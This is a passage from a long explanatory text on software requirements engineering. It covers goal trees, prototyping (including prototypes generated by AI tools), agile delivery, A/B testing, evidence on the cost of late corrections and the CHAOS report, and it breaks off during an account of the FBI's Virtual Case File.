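The manager cares about unused slots because patients wait three weeks for an appointment. The wait matters because some patients get worse in the meantime, and a clinic exists to keep people well. Each of these reasons is true, and each allows more alternatives than the one before. The clinic could shorten the wait by hiring a doctor, and the town could keep people well by improving its housing.

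Van Lamsweerde limits the tree at both ends. At the bottom, the analyst stops breaking down a goal when a single person, device or program can meet it. At the top, the tree includes only goals that those within the system can meet by working together. The manager, receptionists, patients and software can keep booked slots from going to waste, but they cannot hire a doctor if a health authority controls the budget, so the three-week wait stays out of the tree.

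But this rule requires the analyst to already know who is in the system. If the health authority is included, hiring a doctor becomes one of the alternatives. Regev and Wegmann argue that a system has no boundary until an observer decides which elements belong to it. Jackson would limit the analysis to the subject matter of the problem, but van Lamsweerde points out that air conditioning can matter to a handbrake controller even though the two seem unrelated. Security makes the boundary even harder to draw, and he wonders whether the controller's designers should consider a thief who releases the brake.

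For the clinic, a workable test for whether to keep asking "why" is whether the answer could change what the manager orders. Asking why she wanted texts led to the waiting list, but asking why a long wait is bad for patients would not change what a software firm could build for her.

### Whose goal counts

An analyst who has found a higher goal is not entitled to replace the request. The manager may want texts for another reason, such as patients asking for them since a neighbouring clinic began sending them. Van Lamsweerde adopts two criteria from the researcher Yue. A specification is complete if it secures every goal, and a requirement is pertinent if it helps to secure at least one. If a request seems to serve no goal, it may be unnecessary, or the goal it serves may be missing from the tree. The analyst cannot tell which without asking the manager. He should show her what each alternative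 would achieve and let her choose. In van Lamsweerde's experience, the alternatives in a goal tree are at the right level of detail for such decisions.

The manager also has to consider the receptionists, who want patients to cancel by phone. Asking why helps here too, because the receptionists want to offer patients another date, which is compatible with her goal of freeing the line. The program could list the day's cancellations so that the receptionists can call those patients in the afternoon, when the phone is quieter. Van Lamsweerde describes a similar procedure by Robinson, in which analysts trace conflicting requirements back to differences between goals and look for a compromise or substitute at the level of those goals.

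Other goals conflict only in certain circumstances. KAOS calls two goals G₁ and G₂ divergent if there is a condition B under which nobody can meet both:

{B, G₁, G₂, Dom} ⊨ false

The clinic wants to fill every empty slot from the waiting list and to keep two slots a day free for emergencies. These goals conflict when the program offers an empty emergency slot to someone on the list, as the analyst did when he took a booking. The clinic could weaken the first goal, so that the program leaves those two slots alone until noon and then fills them if no urgent case has come up. The exception for start-up and cool-down in the nuclear plant came from weakening a goal in the same way.

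Somebody still has to decide which goal to weaken. Analysts can record priorities in KAOS, but the method does not derive them. In 2001 van Lamsweerde called the choice among alternatives "by and large an open problem". He suggested using soft goals, such as a calm front desk, which have no clear test for whether they have been met. The analyst marks how strongly each alternative helps or harms each soft goal. A second receptionist would make the front desk calmer but cost more, and the marks cannot determine how much calm is worth paying for. The NFR framework, a related method, has rules for combining such marks up the goal tree, but the user has to decide when the result is inconclusive.

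### Experience in industry

Van Lamsweerde reports in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a 2004 conference address, that KAOS had been used in about 20 industrial projects at CEDITI, a company that grew out of his university. The projects included a newspaper's back office, supermarket discounts and support for a hospital emergency service. The models for seven of the systems contained between 56 and 640 goals. A medium-sized project took 3 to 8 person-months. Interviews took 16% of the work, transcripts and other sources 27%, and building the models 33%. A small clinic would be unlikely to pay for this, but its analyst could draw a tree like the one above in an afternoon.

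In most of these projects, the customers agreed that the requirements document was far better than any they had seen. Decision makers studied the goal trees carefully, especially the alternatives, but took little interest in the more technical data diagrams. Most projects did not use formal logic, though the analysts still found its patterns useful for noticing missing goals.

This account comes from the method's leading author and has no comparison group. The consultants may have been good enough to please customers with any method. Customers were also judging a document, and van Lamsweerde acknowledges that the quality of requirements reveals little about the quality of the finished product. He adds that good models are hard to build and that less skilled analysts need more help. Regev and Wegmann (2011) report in *Regulation, the Invisible Part of the Goal Oriented Requirements Engineering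 Iceberg* that the theory has had little scrutiny either. They found that the few papers discussing problems with goal-oriented methods had mostly proposed additions to them.

Several projects also had goals that people could meet only in a certain percentage of cases, and van Lamsweerde says analysts lacked a simple and precise way to reason about them. The clinic has this kind of goal, since no reminder system will fill every slot. Six of the 30 absent patients probably have old numbers. If half of the recovered patients who do get a text fail to reply, about three more slots will stay empty. That would leave nine unused slots a week instead of 30, but "half" is a guess until the clinic sends texts and counts the replies.

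## Prototypes, short iterations and live tests

The clinic's analyst learned about the emergency slots when he offered one to a caller and the receptionist saw at once that he had made a mistake. Analysts use prototypes to provoke this kind of reaction deliberately. A prototype is a simplified or partial version of a system, anything from a paper sketch to a running program, that the analyst shows to clients and users before the developers build the real one.

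Judging a prototype is easier than describing a system in advance, because the user only has to notice that something in front of her is wrong. She does not have to recall every relevant fact about her work and imagine how it would affect a program that does not exist yet. Suppose the analyst sketches the waiting list on paper, with the cancelled slots on the left and patients' names on the right. The receptionist asks which patients need twenty minutes, because some need a double appointment and cannot take a ten-minute slot. She uses this fact every day, but did not mention it when the analyst asked how she fills a cancellation. According to an article on AgileConnection, a site for software practitioners, clients read specifications badly but are very good at picturing how something tangible would work in their own surroundings.

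However, she is judging the sketch at a quiet table and still has to predict whether she would use the list on a Monday morning. Ship surveyors at DNV tried out their new software online every few months, but the developers did not learn from these trials that surveyors also used it to plan the day with a ship's captain.

### Throwaway and evolutionary prototypes

In *Specify First or Build First?*, a survey of studies, Kwan and Berry distinguish two kinds of prototype. Developers build a throwaway prototype quickly to find out the requirements, and discard it once those are settled. They develop an evolutionary prototype into the finished system.

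A throwaway prototype can leave out everything the user does not see, so an analyst can make several and compare the reactions. An evolutionary prototype costs more, but people can do real work with it, which exposes problems that a sketch does not. However, shortcuts from the first week may survive in the final product. This can also happen with a throwaway prototype if a client sees a working screen and wants to use it right away. EDP Analyzer's *Developing Systems by Prototyping* (1981), a trade report from the early days of the method, observed that the first working version of a program often became the final one.

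Both kinds of prototype show only what happens during the demonstration. The paper waiting list does not show what the program should do if two patients accept the same slot in the same second, or if a patient cancels a Monday appointment on Sunday, when nobody is at the desk. It also does not show who can read the patients' details on the server, or how a version for 500 clinics would handle all the replies at nine in the morning.

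Writing a precise specification is a better way to find such cases. Kwan and Berry describe an experiment at British Aerospace in which two teams specified the same security gateway, and one of them also used a formal, mathematical notation. That team asked the customer about 60 questions, and the other asked about 40. Of the formal team's questions, 14% dealt with exceptional conditions, compared with 8% of the other team's, or roughly eight questions against three. This was a single comparison, and the researchers did not report their statistics.

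A prototype can also narrow the client's ideas. People who see an example tend to produce variations on it, which designers call fixation. *Inkspire* (2025), a study of AI sketching tools, reviews earlier research in which polished images caused more fixation than rough sketches. Most of this evidence concerns designers, but it plausibly applies to clients too. A manager who sees a finished-looking reminder screen may discuss its colours and never ask whether reminders would solve the problem. *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (2026) recommends rough prototypes for choosing the right design and polished ones for refining it. Showing the manager two rough sketches, one with reminders and one with cancellation by text, would make it clearer that she has a choice.

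### Seven teams and one program

The best-known comparison of prototyping with specifying took place at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1982. Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt published it in 1984, and Seewaldt later helped to repeat part of it in Denmark. *Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) reports both studies.

In the first experiment, seven teams of two or three graduate students had ten weeks to write the same program, an interactive version of COCOMO, Boehm's method for estimating software costs. Four teams had to present a requirements specification in week 3 and a design specification in week 6. The other three wrote neither, but had to demonstrate a prototype in week 5. The course leaders gave feedback on the specifications and prototypes. At the end, Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt tried each program and independently rated it from 0 to 10 on four qualities.

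| Average per team | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Size, in program instructions | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Working hours | 584 | 325 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 |
| Sum of the four ratings | 18.17 | 18.23 |

The prototyping teams got the same total rating with about 40% less code and 45% less work. Their programs were easier to use and learn, but did less and crashed more easily. Kwan and Berry mention that the difference in size was likely because specifying teams tended to accept a proposed feature as one more sentence in the document, whereas prototyping teams said they would add it if they had time. Most students said they would rather maintain the prototyped programs, even though they thought the specified ones were better designed.

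Seven teams are too few to support firm conclusions, and they were not equally matched. Members of the prototyping teams had an average of 53 months of programming experience, compared with 36 for the others. They also had an average of 18 months of experience with Pascal, the project's language, compared with 7. Some of the saving in hours may therefore come from skill. The prototyping teams were also slightly smaller, so they had fewer hours available.

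A bigger limitation for elicitation is that nobody had a hidden need for the teams to discover, so no team could have built the wrong thing, as the clinic's firm could. Boehm had already published COCOMO's formulas and tables, and the teams had to design only the interface and the file handling. This favoured prototyping, because users can see an interface and about 70% of the code went into it.

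In 1990, two teams at Aalborg University wrote the same program using both specifications and prototypes, choosing at each stage whichever would best reduce the main risks. Their programs were rated higher on all four qualities, with ratings totalling 28. Mathiassen and colleagues do not claim that the mixture caused the higher ratings, because these students also had better tools, took fewer other courses and helped design the experiment. But their programs did not share the weak robustness of the prototyped ones, which is some evidence that the two methods offset each other's weaknesses.

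Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, offer a simpler explanation of why both methods succeed. Developers work through the problem a second time when they write the real program, whether they began with a specification or a prototype. Berry and Wing suggest that this second pass may matter more than the form of the first. The 1982 experiment cannot test this, because every team made a first pass.

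### Prototypes that AI tools generate

Language models have made prototypes much easier to build. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), an interview study, reports that several participants now start by describing what they want to an AI tool instead of making polished pictures of screens. The tool gives them a prototype that runs, and they test whether the sequence of steps works before they work on its appearance.

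In *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer*, Steghöfer (2026) interviewed eight product owners at XITASO, a German software company. Product owners decide what a development team should build. Three used AI tools to make clickable screens that they could change while the customer watched. One said that "the feedback cycle with the customer cannot be accelerated at will". Steghöfer warns that a product owner who works faster than the customer can respond may commit the team to the wrong requirements sooner. He did not interview the customers, and the product owners were his colleagues, who may have played down problems with the tools.

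An AI tool also has to fill in whatever the request leaves out. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people, nearly all under 25, to redesign a health app they used by describing changes to an AI tool. The tool turned vague ideas into screens that people could react to and revise. But they often kept features that the tool had added, and when they asked for a way to talk to the app, the designs mostly ended up as familiar chat windows. Bhat and colleagues note that researchers cannot then easily tell which parts of a design came from the participant. At the clinic, if the manager's generated prototype had a chart of missed appointments by doctor, the analyst should check whether she had asked for it before writing it down as a requirement, because her decision to keep it would be weak evidence that she needs it.

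In a blind comparison with 92 participants, cited in *Rethinking the UI of GenUI*, prototypes made by AI tools were about as usable and efficient as those made by people, but less original. The lower originality matters most early in a project, when a conventional design can keep the client from thinking of a better one.

Evaluations of the tools have a different gap. Kolthoff's doctoral thesis, *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), developed several ways to turn written requirements into screens. People gave the results good scores, but they were judging whether a screen matched the written requirement. By that standard, a screen for scheduling "a text to every patient the day before" would do well, although it would not solve the clinic's problem.

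### Delivering in short cycles

Agile teams go further than showing a prototype by delivering a working part of the system every few weeks, which the client reviews before deciding what comes next. The clinic's firm might deliver plain reminders in the first two weeks, cancellation by text in the next two, and the waiting list after that. If the manager counted unused slots after the first delivery, she would find that they had fallen from 30 a week to a little over 20, which would show her that forgotten appointments were only part of the problem.

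Cao and Ramesh (2008) explain in *Agile Requirements Engineering Practices* that this way of working is appealing because competitors, technology and stakeholders' preferences can change so fast that requirements specified in advance become obsolete before a project ends.

Ramesh, Cao and Baskerville (2010) analysed data from 16 US software organisations. They identified six agile practices, among them face-to-face communication and prototyping, and seven challenges that the practices create. Agile work reduced some risks and made others worse, and none of the practices could deal with two of the risks. One of these was customers who were unable to play their part or did not agree with one another. This is consistent with the NaPiRE survey, in which small agile companies complained of customers who skipped meetings. At the clinic, the manager could approve cancellation by text at every review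 while the receptionists, who had not been invited, went on objecting to it.

The other was the neglect of non-functional requirements, such as security and the ability to handle more users. Sherif, Helmy and Hassan (2022), in *Agile Requirements Engineering's Challenges*, put this first in a list drawn from 15 studies, including the one by Ramesh, Cao and Baskerville. Clients who choose the next feature based on what they have seen have no reason to ask for protection against an attack that has not happened. Frequent reviews can make this worse because they reward visible progress.

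The client does not always decide what to build next. Never Work in Theory's *Requirements Prioritization in Agile Projects* (2011) summarises a study of eight organisations in which some of the agile literature's basic assumptions about setting priorities did not hold in every project.

Kwan and Berry also describe a study by MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti that supports early delivery. It covered 29 products from 17 companies that made internet software in the 1990s, and 14 industry observers rated the products' quality. Products that reached customers earlier in their development tended to get better ratings. The companies reported afterwards how complete each product had been when it first reached customers, and may have misremembered. Good teams may also have working software to show sooner, which would produce the same pattern even if customers' reactions had no effect on quality.

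### Testing ideas on live users

Once a system is in use, its owner can measure whether a change helps by running a controlled experiment, or A/B test. The owner splits users at random between the existing version, A, and a changed version, B, and compares what they do. Because the split is random, a holiday or a news story affects both groups alike. Kohavi (2016) calls the concept trivial in *Online Controlled Experiments*, the slides of a talk by the head of Microsoft's experimentation team.

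According to a 2013 report from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fewer than a third of the ideas that Microsoft's teams had believed in enough to build and test improved the measures they targeted. The share at Bing itself was lower. Kohavi has estimated that roughly a third of ideas helped, a third made no significant difference and a third did harm.

GrowthBook's *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long Term Growth*, a blog post from a company that sells testing software, collects such figures and estimates how often an apparent success is a false one:

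| Where | Ideas that succeeded | Apparent successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% each | 22% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas and 100 of them work. Tests with the usual settings detect 80% of real improvements, or 80 of the 100. Chance also makes 2.5% of the other 900 look like improvements, which adds about 22 false successes. Of the roughly 102 apparent successes, 22% are therefore false. A single favourable test is less trustworthy when a smaller share of a company's ideas work.

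A low success rate is partly a sign that a product is already good, since teams have used up the easy improvements. According to GrowthBook, Microsoft's 33% success rate came after a lot of work refining ideas before testing them. Even so, experts are clearly bad at predicting users' behaviour. Big Think's *Trust Data, Not Instinct* reports that Kohavi offered a shirt to people at Microsoft who could guess the outcomes of experiments, and never had to give one away. The story omits how many people guessed and how many outcomes they had to get right.

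None of these figures shows how well users predict their own behaviour, because the tests record what users do without asking them to predict it. Nisbett and Wilson's review gives reason to doubt that users would be much better at explaining why they act as they do. But an idea that fails a test may still meet a need if the measure is poor or only a few users have that need. In *A Dirty Dozen*, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) call choosing the right measures a key challenge of testing and describe 12 common ways to misread even good ones. The clinic could easily choose the wrong measure by counting missed appointments instead of unused slots. Cancellation by text would then look like a success even if nobody filled the cancelled slots.

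Small organisations also handle too few cases to get quick results from live tests. If reminders reduced unused slots from 15 in every 100 to 10, the clinic would need about 680 appointments with reminders and 680 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 200 appointments a week, this would take about seven weeks. Large websites can get as many visits in seconds, but they too can test only what somebody has thought of building.

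### Whether requirements exist before the system

Kwan and Berry describe a dispute that has lasted for decades. Researchers tend to say that it is illogical to start programming before anyone knows what to program. They argue that requirements change during a project mainly because nobody worked them out properly, and that a mistake costs far more to correct late than early. Programmers and their managers reply that requirements will change however carefully an analyst writes them down, so the time is better spent on building. TechTarget's *How software prototyping beats requirements gathering* quotes an IT manager at California's Legislative Data Center as saying, "There are no written requirements anymore." His team sat down with its customers instead.

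Researchers disagree about whether requirements exist before a project begins. If they do, better elicitation finds more of them and leaves fewer surprises. Goguen and Linde hold that requirements take shape as clients see what is possible, in which case even a perfect interviewer could not collect them all at the start. Late changes don't show which view is right, because a requirement that was missed looks the same in the sixth month as one that has just formed.

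Kwan and Berry argue for specifying first, but their example shows how hard it is to separate specifying from prototyping. Lihua Ou, a student of Berry's, planned to spend two of her ten months on the requirements for a drawing program. Berry, who was also her customer, made her spend almost five, and she wrote 11 versions of a user's manual that served as the specification. Designing, programming and testing then took about four months, and she finished on time, including a version for a second operating system. But Berry had already used prototypes by earlier students, so he knew unusually well what he wanted. Each draft of the manual also gave him something to react to, much as a prototype would.

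In another of their cases, a shortage of money twice delayed the start of a national power plant control system, and the analysts used the time to revise their specification. While writing the second version, they realised that a project based on the first would have been a disaster. For the third, they assumed that the system would use existing commercial software, which made the job far simpler. They had no prototype and apparently no new need, only more time to think, which fits Berry and Wing's idea about the second pass. The finished system came in on budget but almost six months late, and the supplier blamed management rather than the technology.

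Mathiassen and colleagues explain why analysts who specify systems and analysts who experiment need each other's methods. Specifying a system requires simplifying the world, and the analyst has to test the simplification because it may be wrong. Experimenting produces a lot of new information, which the analyst then has to organize.

The clinic has requirements of both kinds. Before the analyst arrived, patients already could not get through on the phone and some needed double appointments, so he could have discovered these problems by asking, watching or checking records. But nobody had considered how long a patient should have to accept a cancelled slot before the program offers it to someone else. If the analyst shows the manager a screen that allows an hour, she may agree to it simply because it is there. He would learn more by asking her to try two versions on yesterday's cancellations,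 one allowing ten minutes and the other an hour.

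## Estimates of what misunderstood requirements cost

The clinic will have to pay for its analyst's interviews, observation, goal tree and sketches. People who argue that such work pays for itself usually cite either how much more an error costs to fix when developers find it late or how many software projects fail.

### The cost of a late correction

The first figure goes back to Barry Boehm. His *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (1983) explained why late corrections are expensive. By the time a project reaches testing, developers have based designs, code, documentation and training material on a mistaken requirement, and they have to rework and retest all of it. He supported this with results from his employer, the defence contractor TRW, and from IBM, GTE and Bell Labs.

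The claim that requirements errors cost more to fix the later they are found goes back to a 1976 paper by Boehm and his 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, according to *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016). One chart adapted from the book shows a requirements error costing about 40 times as much to fix during acceptance testing, when users try the system, as during requirements work. Another, for large systems of the 1970s, shows the cost rising a hundredfold before delivery.

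The value of early checking depends on how many times longer a mistake takes to correct later than now. Suppose an analyst spends 10 hours looking for mistakes and finds four that each take an hour to correct now, for a total of 14 hours. If each would take 2 hours to correct later, the search wastes 6 hours. If each would take 5 hours, it saves 6, and if each would take 100, it saves 386.

Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as fixing it during requirements and design. But they put the ratio at about 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, which would include the clinic's. They added that good architecture can reduce the ratio even in large critical systems by confining most fixes to small modules.

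### How the figures spread

Many people repeated the claim without such qualifications. A paper published by IBM reports that repairing an error costs five to ten times less at the requirements stage than during coding, and twenty times more during maintenance. Multiplying ten by twenty gives the paper's possible saving of 200 to 1. Berry (2022), in the university course slides *Programming During RE*, still gives a difference of two orders of magnitude.

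Bossavit, a former software developer, looked up the original sources of such claims for his book *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect* (2013), he judged that the evidence for Boehm's curve fell below any reasonable research standard, and one of the cited studies had found a 2 to 1 ratio in the opposite direction. He also investigated a popular chart showing a hundredfold rise, which its users credit to the "IBM Systems Science Institute". Slashdot, a technology news site, reports that he found the institute to be a training programme for IBM's own employees. He could find no data behind the chart, and concluded that any data would date from 1981 at the latest and possibly from 1967. Many writers had cited a textbook by Roger Pressman as their source for it.

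The claim also became broader as it spread. Bossavit's post *Diseased disciplines* gives the original labels of one chart, which show that the chart covers only requirements defects. The Project Management Institute's *Cost of Change on Software Teams* applies an exponential rise in cost to defects in general.

Menzies and colleagues traced citations for the claim that errors cost more to fix later, and nearly all led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. One NASA paper listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only the 1981 book drew on real project data. Four of the others were fictitious examples and one was a pen-and-paper exercise. Yet practitioners whom the team asked to rate 11 common beliefs about software agreed most strongly that requirements errors are cheapest to fix early and most expensive to fix in production.

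### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers log their working time in minutes and record every defect that gets past the phase where it arose. The researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it removed. For example, if three people spend 30 minutes each on an inspection and remove nine defects, the time per defect is 10 minutes. This method can exaggerate the time per defect for slow tests, which would make late corrections look slower than they are.

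For errors that arose in the requirements phase, the times were as follows:

| When the team removed the error | Median time | Time that one in ten exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Design inspection | 9 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Code inspection | 13 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Unit test | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Integration test | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
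| System test | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

The differences in the table were not statistically significant, and the median rose nowhere near fortyfold, which would have taken it from 13 minutes to almost nine hours. Across all the types of error, the only combination of phases that stood out was errors from the planning phase fixed in unit tests, which took three times as long to fix as those caught in a requirements review.

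However, the team counted a difference only if it reached 99% confidence and was more than small, and the times varied widely, so the study could have missed a real doubling. The median time for requirements errors did roughly double by the last two kinds of test, while the median for coding errors rose from 10 minutes in code review to 13 in system tests. This is weak evidence that delay affects requirements errors more than coding errors.

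The projects were also small, with a median of six people and 61 days. The four researchers, two of whom worked for the institute that developed the Team Software Process, make no claim about teams that work differently. A team that checks its work at every stage may remove errors before they become expensive.

For misunderstood requirements, the most important gap in the data is at the end of the project. The data stop at delivery, and the researchers reported only combinations of phases with at least 30 defects, which excluded requirements errors removed in acceptance tests. The clinic's manager would probably discover that reminders were not enough only after using the program for a few weeks, which is after the data stop.

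### Which late corrections are still expensive

Boehm's reasoning remains plausible for errors that a lot of other work depends on. A programmer who types the wrong hour for sending reminder texts can correct it by changing one line. But if the firm discovers that most absent patients had not forgotten their appointments, it has to design a waiting list, let patients reply, rewrite the receptionists' instructions and test everything again. Some of this work would have been necessary anyway, so only the part the firm throws away or repeats counts as the cost of the late discovery.

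In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, the software researcher Jones examines recorded repair times and calls the outsized ratios discredited folklore. He notes that many projects fix small mistakes without recording them. If they do this mostly early on, the recorded early fixes will take longer than early fixes usually do, which would hide part of any rise in repair time as a project goes on.

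The cost of a correction also depends on how developers deliver it. In a 2018 mailing-list message, *Another question*, Jones argued that faults are generally cheap to fix when the code is cheap to run, but can be very expensive when a lot of hardware is in the field. According to Menzies and colleagues, Facebook could distribute a new version of its software in 30 minutes. If the firm sold Jackson's lift controller to 500 buildings and the correction required a new sensor, an engineer would have to visit every building.

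None of these ratios includes the harm an error does before anyone fixes it. If the clinic uses reminders alone for ten weeks and about 22 slots a week stay empty, it loses about 220 appointments, even if the correction takes a programmer one afternoon.

### Projects that fail

The second figure comes from the Standish Group, a US research company that has published its CHAOS reports since 1994. In the first report, which Project Smart reprinted as Standish Group's *Chaos Report* (2014), the company wanted to measure how many software projects fail and why. It complained that the computer industry covers up or ignores its failures, whereas engineers investigate fallen bridges. According to O'Reilly's *The CHAOS Report*, it surveyed 365 respondents, who covered 8,380 applications.

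Standish counted a project as successful if it finished on time and on budget with all the features originally specified. A "challenged" project went into operation late, over budget and with fewer features. In 1994, 16% of projects were successful, 53% were challenged and 31% failed. The report also gave an average cost overrun of 189%.

Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns*, tried to find out what Standish's 189% figure meant. Standish's publications described it in three incompatible ways: as an overrun of 189% on challenged projects, as the same overrun on challenged and cancelled projects together, and as a final cost of 189% of the estimate, which is an overrun of 89%. The definition of "challenged" is also unclear, because a project that is on time and on budget but lacks a feature is neither "successful" nor "challenged".

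Three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992 found average overruns of 33% or 34%. Jørgensen and Moløkken asked Standish how it had chosen its projects, and the company replied that telling them would be like giving its business away. They found a later report that described how Standish had asked executives to share "failure stories". If that is how it gathered the 1994 data, unsuccessful projects were probably overrepresented.

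The average overrun Standish reported then fell to 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998, 45% in 2000 and 43% in 2002. Jørgensen and Moløkken doubt that the industry could have improved so quickly, and suspect that Standish's samples became more representative. InfoQ reports that the share of failed projects rose from 31% to 40% between 1994 and 1996 while overruns fell, and that Standish did not publish the 1996 survey while it investigated the shift.

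The inflated figure could do harm. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate, and a report that excused the overrun on the grounds that the industry average was worse.

*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) applied Standish's definitions of project success to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects, and the results did not reflect what had happened in the organisations studied. Standish compares each project with its own forecast, and organisations forecast differently. One that habitually doubles its estimates will have more successes than one that estimates honestly, which will overrun about half the time. Eveleens and Verhoef add that managing projects by these definitions corrupts good estimating, presumably because the easiest way to succeed is to overestimate.

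### A small number of very large overruns

In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen found that 60 to 80% of projects overran their estimates of effort or time, by an average of 30 to 40%. But an average can hide large differences between projects. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) analysed 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average cost of $130 million and found that the typical project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned.

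Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, examined 5,392 IT projects and found that the overruns follow a power law. Managers commonly assume that overruns have a normal distribution, like people's heights, in which extreme values almost never occur. Under a power law, the chance that an overrun X exceeds some large value x is

P(X > x) = (x₀ / x)^α

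where x₀ is the point at which the tail of large overruns begins and α determines how quickly the chance shrinks. Percival, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, a newsletter article about this research, gives α as 0.92 for IT projects. About 12% of the overruns in the tail would then be more than ten times as large as x₀.

When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. Real overruns are limited because clients run out of money or patience, but adding one project with an extreme overrun can still sharply raise a sample's average. Percival reports that 18% of IT projects exceeded their budgets by more than 50%, and that these went over by 453% on average. If every other project had finished on budget, the average overrun across all projects would still be about 82%.

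The earlier surveys that Jørgensen and Moløkken compared with Standish's covered 23 organisations, 191 projects and 89 projects, so they could easily have missed the worst cost overruns. Their average of 33% may therefore be too low, but that does not make Standish's 189% credible.

### What these numbers do not isolate

Overruns have many causes besides misunderstood requirements, and a project can meet its budget while missing the need. Suppose the clinic's firm estimates $20,000 for reminders. If it builds them as requested, it can stay within budget without giving the clinic what it needs. If the analyst discovers the need halfway through and the firm adds cancellation by text and a waiting list for another $9,000, the project goes over budget.

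| | Reminders as requested | Need discovered halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Final cost | $20,000 | $29,000 |
| Cost overrun | 0% | 45% |
| CHAOS category | Successful | Probably challenged |
| Unused slots a week (30 before) | 22 | 9 |

The better project looks worse by either measure of failure. If the manager later orders the missing parts as a separate project, the firm may even record a second success.

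Figures on the causes of project problems don't isolate the cost of misunderstood requirements. Boehm's 1983 paper summarises 151 audits of US government computer systems, which found poor planning in 51%, poor control in 34% and technological problems in 15%. Unclear requirements could have contributed to any of these. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, reports that requirements changed by 25% during an average project at one IBM software organisation, even though IBM set the requirements itself. Both misunderstandings and new circumstances may have caused those changes. Moløkken-Østvold (2004) found that projects for public clients were likely to overrun more than comparable private ones, and that flexible methods may reduce overruns. The NaPiRE survey did ask about requirements, but it collected respondents' opinions about causes.

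Some practitioners calculate a cost anyway. CMCrossroads' *What Is the Cost of a Requirement Error* advises teams that have no records of their own to assume that half of all defects come from requirements and that rework takes 20 to 40% of development effort. The resulting estimate depends mostly on these outside figures rather than measurements of the team's own project.

To isolate the effect of misunderstood requirements, a study would have to start before anyone knew how the projects would turn out. Researchers would record each project's request, its specification and the evidence about the need, all with dates. Judges who did not know the outcome would sort every later change by whether the client had misstated the need, the analyst had misunderstood it, or the need had changed. The researchers would count the hours of work each change wasted and, after delivery, keep measuring how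 far the system fell short of the need.

A firm needs to know both what misunderstood requirements cost and how much of that cost better elicitation would prevent. Suppose it is about to build similar systems for 60 clinics. It could choose 30 at random for an extra day of interviews and observation, then compare the two groups' rework and unused appointment slots over six months. It should report the whole distribution of costs, because one clinic with very high costs could distort the average.

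Sixty clinics would probably be too few to show how often a rare disaster occurs or whether the extra day prevents it. The largest systems are even harder to study this way, because nobody commissions the same national system many times.

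## Three projects that failed on their requirements

For large systems, the fullest records of misunderstood requirements come from official inquiries into projects that went badly. Investigators can read the contracts and question the people who signed them, so they can often determine when a client learned that it was not getting what it needed. Three such projects, each meant to replace an old system, are the FBI's Virtual Case File, the payroll system of Queensland's public health service, and the finance system of Birmingham City Council in England. They failed to meet their clients' needs for different reasons: the stated requirement did not capture the need, an assumption about the environment was false, or the specification fell short of the requirement.

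### The FBI's Virtual Case File

In 2000 FBI agents kept their case files on paper and used a computer system called Automated Case Support (ACS) largely as a backup. Uploading one document to ACS took 12 screens, and some staff avoided it altogether. That November, Congress gave the FBI $379.8 million for Trilogy, a three-year programme to supply new computers, new networks and better software for investigations. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General audited the programme in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005).

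In June 2001 the FBI hired a contractor, SAIC, to improve five of its 42 investigative programs. It mainly asked for a web interface to its Automated Case Support system (ACS), so that agents could use a mouse. One project manager told the auditors that the FBI's IT managers had chosen the five programs by assuming what would help agents most, without evaluating what the organisation needed. The FBI replied that agents used these five most often.

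Agents needed to find and share information held by other offices. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the FBI concluded that a web interface to ACS would not let them do this. Its mission had shifted from investigating crimes to preventing terrorism, so part of the need was new. But the Inspector General had reported as early as 1990 that the FBI's main investigative systems were hard to use and that few agents used them. He also found that the shortcomings of ACS had contributed to the FBI's failure to give hundreds of documents to the defendants in the Oklahoma City bombing case. Agents who avoided ACS could have explained in 2000 why a new interface would not be enough.

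The FBI worked out what it needed in Joint Application Development workshops between January and June 2002, with both of Trilogy's main contractors present. The participants dropped the plan to replace the five programs separately and designed the Virtual Case File. Agents would enter each case once, in an electronic file that replaced the paper one, and could find it from any office with a single search. The resulting request was much closer to what the FBI needed, but SAIC had already held its contract for more than six months. Another project manager estimated that Trilogy's scope grew by about 80%. At a Senate Appropriations Committee hearing, published as *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Information Technology Modernization Program, Trilogy* (2005), Senator Patrick Leahy counted 36 modifications to the software contract.

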